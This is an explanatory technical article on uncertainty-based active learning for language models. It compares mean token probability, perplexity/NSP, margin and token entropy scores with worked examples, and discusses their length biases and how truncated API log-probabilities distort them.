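# Choosing examples to label by a language model's own uncertainty: token probability, token entropy and lexical similarity

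## How a language model is used to choose examples for labelling

Active learning is a way of training a machine-learning model in rounds, using the current model to help choose which unlabelled examples to label next. In text generation, an unlabelled example is an input without a reference output, such as a sentence nobody has translated yet. An annotator supplies the missing output; this is usually a person, but it can be a stronger language model. The aim is for a few hundred well-chosen examples to improve the model as much as several times that number chosen at random.

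Labels cost money, and *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of up to five dollars a sentence for specialised translation. For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Of the 138 who had ever run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that the shortage still holds the field back. Respondents also described 33 recent projects with human annotators. The most common method was uncertainty sampling, in which annotators label the examples the current model is least certain about.

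### One round of active learning

Most work uses the pool-based form. The researcher starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool of inputs without reference outputs, and trains the model on the labelled set. The model then processes every input in the pool, and a formula called the acquisition function turns each result into a score. The annotator labels a batch of the highest-scoring inputs, and the researcher moves the batch from the pool to the labelled set and retrains the model. The remaining inputs are then scored again, because the retrained model will be uncertain about different inputs. This process repeats until the budget runs out or the model does well enough on a test set.

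Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning for Natural Language Generation*, ran this loop on tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing, with pools of 10,000 inputs. They used FLAN-T5 Large, a model already trained to follow written instructions. They added 20 labelled examples in each of the first ten rounds and 100 in each of the next eight, for a total of 1,000. After every round they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on all the examples labelled so far. Because the model could attempt each task from an instruction alone, they did not need the randomly drawn set of labelled examples that the traditional set-up starts with.

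*A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) divides acquisition functions into two families. Informativeness functions score each input by itself, often by how uncertain the model is about it. Representativeness functions compare inputs with one another and favour those that are typical of the pool or unlike the examples already labelled. Projects often combine the two. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus on technology-facilitated gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, chose its first batch purely for variety and also used uncertainty from the second batch on.

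### Random selection and simulated annotators

Almost any additional training data improves a model, so a gain after labelling 500 uncertain examples doesn't show that the selection method helped. The fair comparison is with a second model that has the same architecture and training procedure but is trained on 500 examples drawn at random from the pool. Random selection is a stronger baseline than it sounds. It requires no model computation, whereas an acquisition function requires running the model over the whole pool in every round. It also gives a representative sample of the pool, while a batch of uncertain examples is skewed by design.

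Researchers either fix the number of labels and compare the models' accuracy, or fix the accuracy and compare how many labels each method needed to reach it. The two figures can look very different. Accuracy rises more slowly as labelled data accumulates, so a gain of one point in accuracy can correspond to needing many fewer labels.

Paying annotators again for every method, dataset and repetition would be too expensive. The main experiment of Perlitz and colleagues alone took 4,050 runs of training and inference. Researchers therefore simulate the annotator by hiding the labels of an already labelled dataset and revealing each one only when the acquisition function selects its input. In *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, Margatina and Aletras (2023) point out that simulations treat every label as costing the same. Inputs that are hard for a classifier are often hard for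 people too, so a batch of uncertain examples may take longer to label than a random batch of the same size. Ignoring this difference can make simulations overstate the savings from active learning. Margatina and Aletras argue that simulations may also understate what active learning can do in practice, because public datasets tend to be cleaner than real pools and to have classes of more similar size. A saving measured in simulation is thus only a rough guide to what a project would save.

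### How a language model produces text

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the input and the tokens written so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same input can give different outputs. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it produces an end marker.

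The probability of a whole output y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, for an input x is the product of the probabilities at the separate steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the output has probability 0.36, the product of the three. Since no factor exceeds one, long outputs have small probabilities even when they are good. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12. Ranking by the raw product therefore tends to put long outputs first for labelling, and most scores divide by length in some way to prevent this.

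Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable output, because a slightly less likely first token can lead to a much more likely continuation. Finding the most probable output with certainty would require searching all possible outputs. In practice, researchers use the probability of the output they decoded in place of the highest probability.

### Entropy, and two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

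H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Suppose that a model is translating a phrase and gives "big" a probability of 0.5, "large" 0.25 and "huge" 0.25. Each of the three contributes 0.5, and the entropy is 1.5 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 the entropy would be only about 0.16 bits.

In the first case the entropy is high, but the model may not be making a mistake, because any of the three adjectives could be correct. This is data uncertainty (also called aleatoric uncertainty), which remains because several outputs are valid or the data are noisy. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) is the doubt that more training data could remove, such as doubt about a technical term that was rare in training. An annotation budget ought to be spent on examples with model uncertainty, but a single distribution over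 tokens looks the same for both kinds.

Monte Carlo dropout is one way to distinguish an input that leaves a model consistently unsure from one on which its predictions conflict. It runs the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and compares the outputs. *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (Jacobs, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with a choice between two classes. In the first case, every run gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the runs agree perfectly. In the second, half the runs give the first class a probability of 1 and the other half give the second class a probability of 1, so the runs contradict each other completely. The average prediction is 50/50 in both cases, with an entropy of one bit. A score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) separates the cases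 by subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs from the entropy of the average prediction. It is zero in the first case and one bit in the second.

### From classifying news to labelling words

Uncertainty sampling for text goes back to *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994). The classifier had to decide whether a news title belonged to a given category, and was tested on ten categories that each covered at most 0.5% of the titles. In each round, it estimated the probability that each title belonged to the category. The researchers then added the four titles with probabilities nearest 0.5 to the training set, taking their labels from the newswire's own keywords. With 999 labelled titles, the classifier usually did at least as well as one trained on all 319,463. In some cases, random selection needed 500 times as many labels to do as well.

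Lewis and Gale cautioned against taking that figure at face value. For six of the ten categories, training on the small sample gave better results than training on the complete dataset, which suggests that their training method worked poorly on large datasets. The rarity of the categories also contributed to the figure. If one title in 1,000 belongs to a category, 500 randomly chosen titles will usually include no positive example, so almost any directed search will do better.

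Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, applied the idea to sequence labelling, where the model labels each word instead of the whole text, for example to mark the names of people and companies. One of their scores, least confidence, is one minus the probability of the most likely sequence of labels. Another, token entropy, is the entropy of the label at each word, averaged over the sentence. Averaged over eight datasets, the area under the learning curve (maximum 150) was 91.6 for least confidence and 83.1 for random selection. Token entropy reached 78.0, worse than random selection, but rose to 90.7 when the researchers summed the entropies instead of averaging them. The averaged version sometimes gave high scores to short sentences with few names or none.

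Shen, Yun and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition*, found that least confidence picked too many long sentences, which take more work to annotate, so they averaged the log-probability over the words. With this score, their neural network came within 1% of the best results from training on all the data, using 24.9% of the English data and 30.1% of the Chinese. These percentages do not show how well the network would have done with a random quarter of the data.

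### How much uncertainty scores save in classification

Later work on classification used pretrained networks such as BERT, and selecting examples by uncertainty has worked fairly well with them. Schröder, Niekler and Potthast (2021), in *Revisiting Uncertainty-based Query Strategies for Active Learning with Transformers*, labelled 525 examples from each of five datasets. BERT's mean accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 91.7% across three uncertainty scores, compared with 89.9% for random selection. DistilRoBERTa, a smaller network, reached 90.1% to 90.4%, compared with 88.4%. The advantage looks larger when measured by the number of labels needed. *ATGen* (Tsvigun, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier studies that active learning reached the same quality with three to six times fewer labels, both in classifying texts and in labelling words. Imbalanced data seem to help, as they did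 in 1994. One earlier study reviewed in *Op-Fed* (2025) found that active learning with BERT beat random selection by the widest margin where some classes were much rarer than others.

*On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification* (Ghose and Nguyen, 2024) found less dependable gains. It compared four acquisition functions with random selection at equal numbers of labels, using seven kinds of classifier on five datasets. Active learning did worse than random selection in 51.82% of the comparisons. With RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT and the only network the study fine-tuned end to end, it did worse in only 7.71%, but the average gain was about 1%. So uncertainty sampling rarely harms a fine-tuned classifier and usually improves its accuracy slightly, but with older kinds of classifier the odds of beating random selection are closer to even.

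### What changes when the output is text

Perlitz and colleagues explain why this record may not carry over to text generation. A classifier normally has one correct answer to find, so probability spread over several classes is a sign that it may be wrong. But a paraphrase or a summary can take many correct forms, and a model that spreads its probability over all of them will look uncertain even though it is doing what its users want.

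The other reason is the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible outputs of 20 tokens. Settles and Craven could use an efficient algorithm to compute the exact entropy over all label sequences, because each label in their model depended directly only on its neighbours. That algorithm doesn't work for a language model, which conditions every token on all the earlier ones, so the uncertainty measures use only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. Mean token probability and mean token entropy use the token distributions along one output, and lexical similarity compares the wording of several sampled outputs.

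Choosing examples by any of these scores assumes that uncertain outputs tend to be wrong, and that labelling the inputs a model gets wrong improves it the most. Both assumptions date back to the start of this approach. Lewis and Gale compared their method to training on misclassified examples, except that without labels the classifier itself has to predict which examples it misclassifies.

Choosing examples by uncertainty assumes that the model does badly on inputs with high uncertainty scores, and that correct outputs for those inputs make good training data. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If an input has many valid outputs, its score may be high even though the model already handles it well. Even a perfect detector of errors could choose poor training data, because a model can fail on an input that is garbled or very unlike the rest, and a correct output for it may be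 of little use for other inputs. Researchers can test the first assumption by comparing the scores of a set of outputs with some measure of their quality. To test the second, they have to train models on different selections of examples and compare the results on the test set.

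## Mean token probability

The simplest uncertainty score for generated text uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose. In *Active Learning Approaches to Enhancing Neural Machine Translation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had their model translate every sentence in the pool by greedy decoding, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the tokens of each translation. They sent the sentences with the lowest averages to the translator. The score takes almost no computation beyond generating the output, because the model already computes the probabilities to choose the tokens.

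Zhao and colleagues subtracted each of the token probabilities p₁ to pₙ from one, so that a high score means high uncertainty:

least-confident score = [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)] / n

The uncertainty score is one minus the mean token probability. For an output with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the mean is 0.73 and the score is 0.27.

The name causes some confusion, because Settles and Craven defined "least confidence" as one minus the probability of the whole sequence, which would be 0.64 for the same three tokens. *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also uses the product of the token probabilities, but negates it, while *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) subtracts it from one. The second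 paper's tasks included classifying financial headlines, where an answer is only a few tokens long and the two definitions give similar rankings, but the rankings can be very different for a paragraph of text.

### Log-probability, perplexity and NSP

Many papers average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, use

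mean log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

with natural logarithms. The value is zero if every token had probability 1, and it becomes more negative as the model becomes less certain. Reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm gives perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)

If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had picked from four equally likely tokens at each step. A model that was certain throughout would have a perplexity of 1.

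Undoing the logarithm without reversing the sign gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the nth root of their product. Tsvigun, Lysenko and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*, subtract it from one to get the normalised sequence probability (NSP):

NSP = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) = 1 − 1/perplexity

Despite its name, NSP is high when the model is uncertain. Mean log-probability, perplexity and NSP always rank a pool in the same order, so the annotator receives the same inputs whichever one is used. NSP is easier to read because it always lies between 0 and 1.

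The summarisation paper credits NSP to *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2007), but the formula there is different. Ueffing and Ney wanted to flag the words in a machine translation that were probably wrong. In several of their methods, they took a long list of candidate translations and gave each word the total probability of the candidates containing it, as a share of the probability of the whole list. For example, if the candidates are "we can do that" (0.5), "we can do this" (0.3) and "we could do that" (0.2), the word "can" has a probability of 0.8, regardless of the words before it. To rerank whole translations, Ueffing and Ney multiplied the word probabilities together, without taking a root or dividing by length.

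In *Active Learning for Statistical Phrase-based Machine Translation* (2009), Haffari, Roy and Sarkar normalised the system's confidence in each translation by sentence length, and credited the idea to a different 2007 paper by Ueffing and others. The score worked poorly for choosing sentences to translate, and NSP later did no better than random selection in summarisation. Tsvigun and colleagues still include NSP among the selection methods in ATGen, their 2025 toolkit for current language models.

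### How the choice of mean can reverse a ranking

The least-confident score uses the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, and NSP uses the geometric mean. The two scores can rank the same inputs differently by uncertainty, as in this example with two outputs of four tokens each.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Mean token probability | 0.70 | 0.65 |
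| Least-confident score | **0.30** | **0.35** |
| Mean log-probability | −0.65 | −0.43 |
| Perplexity | 1.92 | 1.54 |
| NSP | **0.48** | **0.35** |

A researcher who can afford one label would buy it for B when using the least-confident score and for A when using NSP.

The difference comes from the last token of A. In an arithmetic mean, a single token can add at most 1/n to the score, however improbable it is. Even if the last token's probability were almost zero, A's least-confident score would rise only to 0.325, still below B's. NSP averages logarithms, which have no such limit, so lowering the last probability from 0.1 to 0.01 raises A's NSP from 0.48 to 0.71. NSP is never lower than the least-confident score, and the two are equal only when every token has the same probability, as in B.

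Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the uncertainty about the last token is model uncertainty or data uncertainty, and neither mean distinguishes the two. Under greedy decoding, a chosen token with a probability of 0.1 means that no other token had a higher probability, so the model spread its probability over at least ten tokens. If the token begins the name of an unfamiliar drug, A is worth labeling. If it begins a closing sentence that could start in a dozen ways, B might be the better choice.

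### The margin between the two likeliest tokens

A token's probability doesn't show how close the runner-up came. Suppose that the model chooses a word with probability 0.5. In one case the second choice had 0.45, and in another the remaining half was spread thinly over hundreds of words, none above 0.02. Both words contribute the same amount to the least-confident score and to NSP. The margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities, is 0.05 in the first case and at least 0.48 in the second. Zhao and colleagues average it over the output and put a minus sign in front so that a high value means uncertainty:

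margin score = −(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

where mₜ is the margin at step t.

Settles and Craven had described a margin between the two most probable label sequences for a whole sentence. That margin is poorly suited to generated text, where the two most probable outputs may differ only by a comma. The token version doesn't require a search for a second output, but it has a similar weakness at each step. Two synonyms with similar probabilities give a tiny margin, even though neither would be a mistake. The score also uses only the two highest token probabilities, so it gives the thinly spread distribution in the example a low uncertainty.

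### Summing, averaging and output length

Like the raw product, a sum of negative log-probabilities favours long outputs. The sum grows in proportion to length, as *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) points out. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the sum is 1.05 for ten tokens and 4.2 for forty, although the model's uncertainty per token is the same.

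Favouring long outputs is less obviously a mistake. Settles and Craven, who got better results with sums than with averages, argued that a selection method should not discourage long sequences if they contain more information. Whether it should depends partly on how annotators charge. Zhao and colleagues counted their translation budget in words, so longer sentences cost more. In that case the average makes sense as a rough measure of uncertainty per paid word. If every example costs the same, a longer output with the same average provides more uncertain tokens for the same price, which strengthens the case for summing.

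Averaging doesn't remove the effect of length either. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B translate sentences, summarise news articles and solve school mathematics problems, using 2,000 inputs from each dataset. They then fitted a straight line to each uncertainty score against output length. Uncertainty based on the whole sequence rose with length but perplexity fell, so averaging had replaced a bias against short outputs with a bias against long ones. In translation, quality barely changed with length, so neither slope reflected how hard the inputs were. In mathematics, longer solutions were wrong more often, yet their perplexity was lower. An acquisition function based on perplexity would tend to pass over these long solutions, which are the most likely to need correcting.

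One reason is that later tokens are often easy to predict from earlier ones. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a category called "Business & Finance", where "Finance" may be nearly certain once the model has written "Business &". Suppose that a model gives a one-token name a probability of 0.4, for an NSP of 0.60. If the same name took two tokens, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.99, the NSP would be 0.37. With three tokens of probability 0.99 after the first, it would be 0.21. The NSP falls even though the model is about equally unsure which name to write in all three cases. *LBR* (2026), which studies language models that recommend products, found the same problem with product titles. Dividing by length treats all tokens as equally informative, which can favour long titles made up mostly of predictable tokens.

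Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by subtracting from each score the value that their fitted line predicts for an output of that length:

corrected score = score − (a × length + b)

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. An output then counts as uncertain if its score is high for its length. Fitting the line takes only scores and lengths, which a researcher already has for the whole unlabelled pool. For summaries and mathematics, where quality itself changes with length, the method adds a second line fitted to quality, and this requires reference outputs. They are scarce in the early rounds of active learning. The correction improved how well the scores ranked outputs by quality, but Vashurin and colleagues did not use it to choose training data.

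Another approach is to give more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes TokenSAR, which takes a weighted average of the log-probabilities in this way. This would reduce the influence of predictable word endings and function words, but it requires estimating how much each token matters.

### One doubtful token in a fluent sentence

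An average can also hide a single low-probability token. In a translation of 20 tokens, suppose 19 have a probability of 0.95 and one, a dosage, has 0.05. Its least-confident score is 0.095. A translation with 0.9 for every token scores 0.10, so it would go to the annotator first, although none of its tokens has a low probability. NSP reverses this ranking, scoring the translation with the uncertain dosage 0.18 and the other 0.10. But NSP also fails when the text is long enough. If the first translation had 100 tokens, 99 at 0.95 and the dosage at 0.05, its NSP score would be 0.08, below the other translation's 0.10.

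Fomicheva and colleagues proposed measuring how much the token probabilities vary within a sentence. They point out that probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5, but may come from a very different kind of translation. Their score is the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities:

spread = √(mean of (log pₜ)² − (mean of log pₜ)²)

The spread is 0.95 for output A and 0 for output B in the table above. The paper's example counts against the arithmetic mean in particular, since the mean log-probability already separates the two pairs, at −1.20 and −0.69. The spread ignores the overall level of the probabilities, so a sentence with 0.1 for every token has a spread of zero, the same as a sentence with 0.99 for every token. It therefore works better alongside an average than in place of one.

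A more direct remedy is to score the output by its worst token. Ueffing and Ney recorded the lowest word probability in each translation as a sign that it contained an error. Bhatt and colleagues introduced min margin, which scores an output by its smallest margin. They reasoned that if two outputs have the same average margin, the one with the smaller minimum is more likely to change if the model sometimes takes its second choice. Using the minimum again favors long outputs, since more tokens mean more chances of a low probability or a small margin. A single choice between two synonyms can also determine the score of a whole paragraph.

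### Which text the score is computed on

The formulas above work on any text to which the model assigns probabilities. Papers use similar names for the scores whether they are computed on the model's own output, the input prompt or the reference answer. The scores described so far use the model's own output, so they measure how sure the model was of what it wrote, not whether it was right.

Scoring the input prompt takes less compute, because the model reads the text once and doesn't have to generate anything. This works for most current language models, which treat prompt and answer as one continuous text. A translation model with a separate network for reading the source sentence assigns probabilities only to the translation. A prompt with high perplexity is unusually worded or comes from a subject that was rare in training, but the task may still be easy, as when a question full of spelling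 mistakes has a simple answer. A plainly worded question about an unsolved problem will have low perplexity even though it is hard to answer.

The third text is the reference answer. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge in the training data affects a model's answers, computes the geometric mean of the token probabilities for the correct answer. The model receives the question and the correct answer as one text and assigns each answer token a probability based on everything before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. The mean shows how strongly the model favours the correct answer, even if it would have written a different one.

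Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia with "Sydney", at a probability of 0.9, and gives "Canberra" 0.05. If each name is one token, NSP is 0.10 for the model's own output and 0.95 for the reference answer. The high score on the reference answer would show that the model is wrong, but computing it requires the label. Before labelling, NSP can be computed only on the model's own output, and that score would put the question near the bottom of the list of examples to label.

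Bhatt and colleagues make the same distinction between their problem and pruning instruction datasets, where researchers discard part of a dataset that already has responses. Pruning methods can use those responses to decide what to keep, because their purpose is to save training time. Researchers who simulate active learning could also use the hidden reference answers to select examples, but the selection would then look better than it could be in a real project.

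If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a researcher also has to decide how much of the output to score. *LUMOS* places the model's reasoning between the question and the reference answer, so that the answer's probability depends on the reasoning. If the reasoning has 500 tokens and the answer has three, the mean token probability over the whole output depends almost entirely on the reasoning. The mean over the answer alone may be close to 1 even when the reasoning was shaky, because the model has already reached a conclusion by then.

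## Token entropy

Mean token probability uses only the probability of the token the model wrote at each step. Token entropy is the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, so it also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of one bit, or 0.69 nats if calculated with natural logarithms.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the entropies H₁ to Hₙ over the n steps of each translation:

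mean token entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

They also tried total token entropy, which is the sum without the division, because they were unsure whether a selection method should discourage long sentences. Fomicheva and colleagues use the mean, under the name Softmax-Ent, to estimate translation quality. They reason that a word is probably correct if a few words have most of the probability, and that quality is probably low if the distribution is nearly flat.

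Entropy, like perplexity, is computed from log-probabilities. The negative log-probability of a token measures how surprising it is, and entropy is the average surprise of a token drawn at random from the distribution. Greedy decoding picks the least surprising token, so the entropy at a step is never lower than the negative log-probability of the chosen token. The gap is wide when the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely tokens.

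### One rival or fifty

Suppose the model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.5. The remaining 0.5 could all belong to one other token, or it could be split among fifty others at 0.01 each.

| | One rival | Fifty rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.49 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 2.65 |

Token probability is the same in both cases. The step with fifty competing tokens is more uncertain by entropy, while the step with one is more uncertain by margin. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, all three scores would rank steps in the same order.

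As with the choice of mean, which ranking is better depends on which tokens are competing. In a translation from a language whose pronouns don't mark gender, the model might be choosing only between "she" and "he", and a label would settle that choice for that sentence but not for any other.

Entropy is also sensitive to very unlikely tokens if there are enough of them. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 others have 0.0001 each, the entropy is 1.02 nats. Measured by entropy, this step is more uncertain than an even choice between two tokens, which is hard to defend.

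### Steps with many right continuations

An even choice among k tokens has an entropy of log k, whether the tokens are synonyms or would state conflicting facts. Flexible word order can raise entropy in the same way as synonyms. If a translation is equally likely to begin "Yesterday she arrived" or "She arrived yesterday", the first token has an entropy of 0.69 nats, although neither version would be a mistake.

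Synonyms also lower the token probability, but entropy rises faster as the number of options grows. With ten equally likely openings instead of two, the entropy of the first token more than triples, from 0.69 to 2.30 nats, while its contribution to the least-confident score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Open-ended prompts would therefore tend to rank highest in a pool of mixed instructions. A request for a poem about the sea has many good first words, whereas a sum has one right answer, even if the model gets it wrong.

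Much of this harmless entropy arises at the start of an answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) gives the example of a model asked about the capital of France, which may answer "The capital of France is Paris" or "It's Paris". Several first tokens may be likely even when the model is certain of the city. Uncertainty about phrasing raises mean token entropy as much as uncertainty about the answer would.

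Early tokens also have less text before them to narrow the options. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured the next-token entropy of Qwen, a family of open models, on existing texts while varying the amount of preceding text given to the model. When the context was lengthened from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, the average entropy of a token dropped by 1.3–1.4 bits in books and by slightly more, 1.4–1.5 bits, in scientific documents. The model's surprisal on the actual text exceeded its entropy by at most 4% at every context length, so the drop was not due to growing overconfidence. In a pool that mixes one-line questions with questions about a long attached document, the one-line questions may have higher entropy even if the model handles both equally well.

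Entropy can also be high because the input leaves out information. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) studies models that translate plain-language requests into network switch commands. It separates the entropy of command keywords from that of values such as interface names. High entropy on the values suggests that the request left them out, while high entropy on the keywords suggests uncertainty about the task or the vendor's syntax. This distinction would be useful for choosing training data, because a label that corrects the syntax helps with every later request of that type. If a request doesn't mention the interface, the annotator can only pick one of several possible values, which teaches the model little it could use elsewhere.

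Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found these problems in the related task of choosing which test questions to label to estimate a model's accuracy without labelling them all. Selecting by mean token entropy did no better than random sampling. They attributed this partly to paraphrase, which raises the entropy of questions that aren't difficult, and partly to overconfidence, which compresses current models' entropy scores into a narrow band near zero. The result isn't strong evidence against token entropy, because a score based on meaning also failed in the same set-up, and they concluded that the main fault lay in how the set-up weighted the chosen questions.

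### How easy tokens dilute the average

Averaging token entropy, like averaging token probability, can hide a single step where the model is uncertain. Suppose a model has to name the city that hosted a peace conference, and it divides its probability evenly among eight cities. The entropy at that step is 2.08 nats. If the answer is only the city's name, and the name is one token, the mean token entropy is also 2.08. If the answer is a 20-token sentence and the other 19 tokens have an entropy of 0.02 each, the mean drops to 0.12.

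Total token entropy is 2.08 for the one-word answer and 2.46 for the sentence, so the easy tokens add little unless the output is very long.

An average also discards the order of the entropies. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained classifiers to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported outputs) from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Their measure was F1, which balances missed hallucinations against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only summary statistics for the whole output scored at most 0.43, while those that processed the steps in order scored between 0.55 and 0.67. An active learning project could not easily copy this, because the training set contained about 60,000 labelled responses.

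A smaller correction is to combine the average entropy with the largest values reached at any step, as Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) do in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. They learn the weights from answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and suggest that hundreds to thousands of these would be realistic. In the early rounds of active learning, that could be the entire labeling budget.

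Hoche and colleagues instead give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. They trained a separate network to recognise whether two answers state the same fact, and took the weights from its internal values. The chance that a wrong answer scored higher than a right one rose from 0.640 to 0.678, averaged over 18 combinations of model and question set (guessing would give 0.5). On HotpotQA, one of the six question sets, it fell from 0.738 to 0.699.

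### Truncated distributions

Researchers who run a model on their own hardware have the full probability distribution at every step, so they can compute the entropy immediately and discard the probabilities. Commercial interfaces return much less. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most probable tokens.

Papers differ in how they compute an entropy from such a list. Moslonka and colleagues add up −p log p for the returned tokens and ignore the rest. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which uses entropy to locate errors in text transcribed by GPT-4o, treats all the missing tokens as one extra token. Shapiro and colleagues rescale the returned probabilities to sum to one. The table shows the results of each method for the top 20 tokens of the distributions described above.

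| Entropy in nats | One rival at 0.5 | Fifty rivals at 0.01 | 1,000 rivals at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.69 | 2.65 | 1.02 |
| Missing tokens ignored | 0.69 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| Missing tokens as one token | 0.69 | 1.58 | 0.34 |
| Probabilities rescaled | 0.69 | 1.40 | 0.02 |

Every method underestimates entropy whenever tokens are missing, and the error is largest for the flattest distributions. Truncation also reverses a ranking: the step with 1,000 rivals has a higher entropy than the step with one when all tokens are counted, but a much lower entropy when only 20 are. The truncated ranking is arguably better here, since the chosen token in the step with 1,000 rivals has a probability of 0.9.

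At most steps the loss is small. Shapiro and colleagues found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models, and the top five between 88% and 98%. In 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-3.1, Moslonka and colleagues found that the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. But a median describes the typical step, and an acquisition function looks for unusual ones. The most entropy that truncation can hide is

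maximum missing entropy = Q × log(N / Q)

where Q is the missing probability and N is the number of tokens that could share it. Moslonka and colleagues restricted sampling to the 50 likeliest tokens, which leaves 30 unseen if the interface returns 20. A missing 5% could then hide at most 0.32 nats. Spread over the rest of Mistral-Small's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the same 5% could hide 0.74 nats, more than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

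Where an interface returns no probabilities, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends sampling several outputs and counting how often each next token appears. If three tokens appear in 60%, 30% and 10% of the samples, the estimated entropy is 0.90 nats. This works best for the first token, because the sampled outputs soon diverge and later tokens follow different text. The number of samples also limits how high the estimate can go. Ten samples can never give more than 2.30 nats, so they would underestimate the entropy of the example with fifty rivals.

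### Which interfaces return probabilities

OpenAI has further restricted access to log-probabilities for its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Users described the situation on the company's developer forum in early 2026. One of them, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" as the usual response from models in the GPT-5 series. According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. However, the user who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get log-probabilities from both of those models by switching reasoning off, except when requiring answers in a fixed data format, which is how many people would collect classification labels.

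These limits matter less for active learning than for checking a commercial model's answers. The researcher usually has the weights of the model being trained, so the full distribution is available. The limits still matter if the researcher fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface or uses a commercial model to choose examples for a smaller one.

### Entropy over whole outputs

The entropy of the distribution over whole outputs is a different quantity from token entropy:

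H(Y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

where the sum covers every possible output y for the input x. It equals the average total token entropy of outputs sampled from the model. The total along a single greedy output can be far from that average. Suppose that a model answers a question with "Yes" at a probability of 0.6 and "No" at 0.4. After "Yes" it always stops, and after "No" it adds one of 100 equally likely explanations. Greedy decoding produces "Yes", for a total token entropy of 0.67 nats. The entropy over whole outputs is 2.52 nats, because 40% of the time the model goes on to choose an explanation, which adds 4.61 nats. Mean token entropy doesn't estimate this quantity at all, since it divides by length.

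Exact entropy over whole label sequences and total token entropy performed similarly with Settles and Craven's word-labelling models, scoring 91.4 and 90.7. But their token entropy used each label's probability averaged over all possible labels for the other words, whereas a language model's token entropy depends on the particular tokens it has already written. Once the model has written "Sydney", the rest of the sentence may have low entropy even if "Canberra" was almost as likely.

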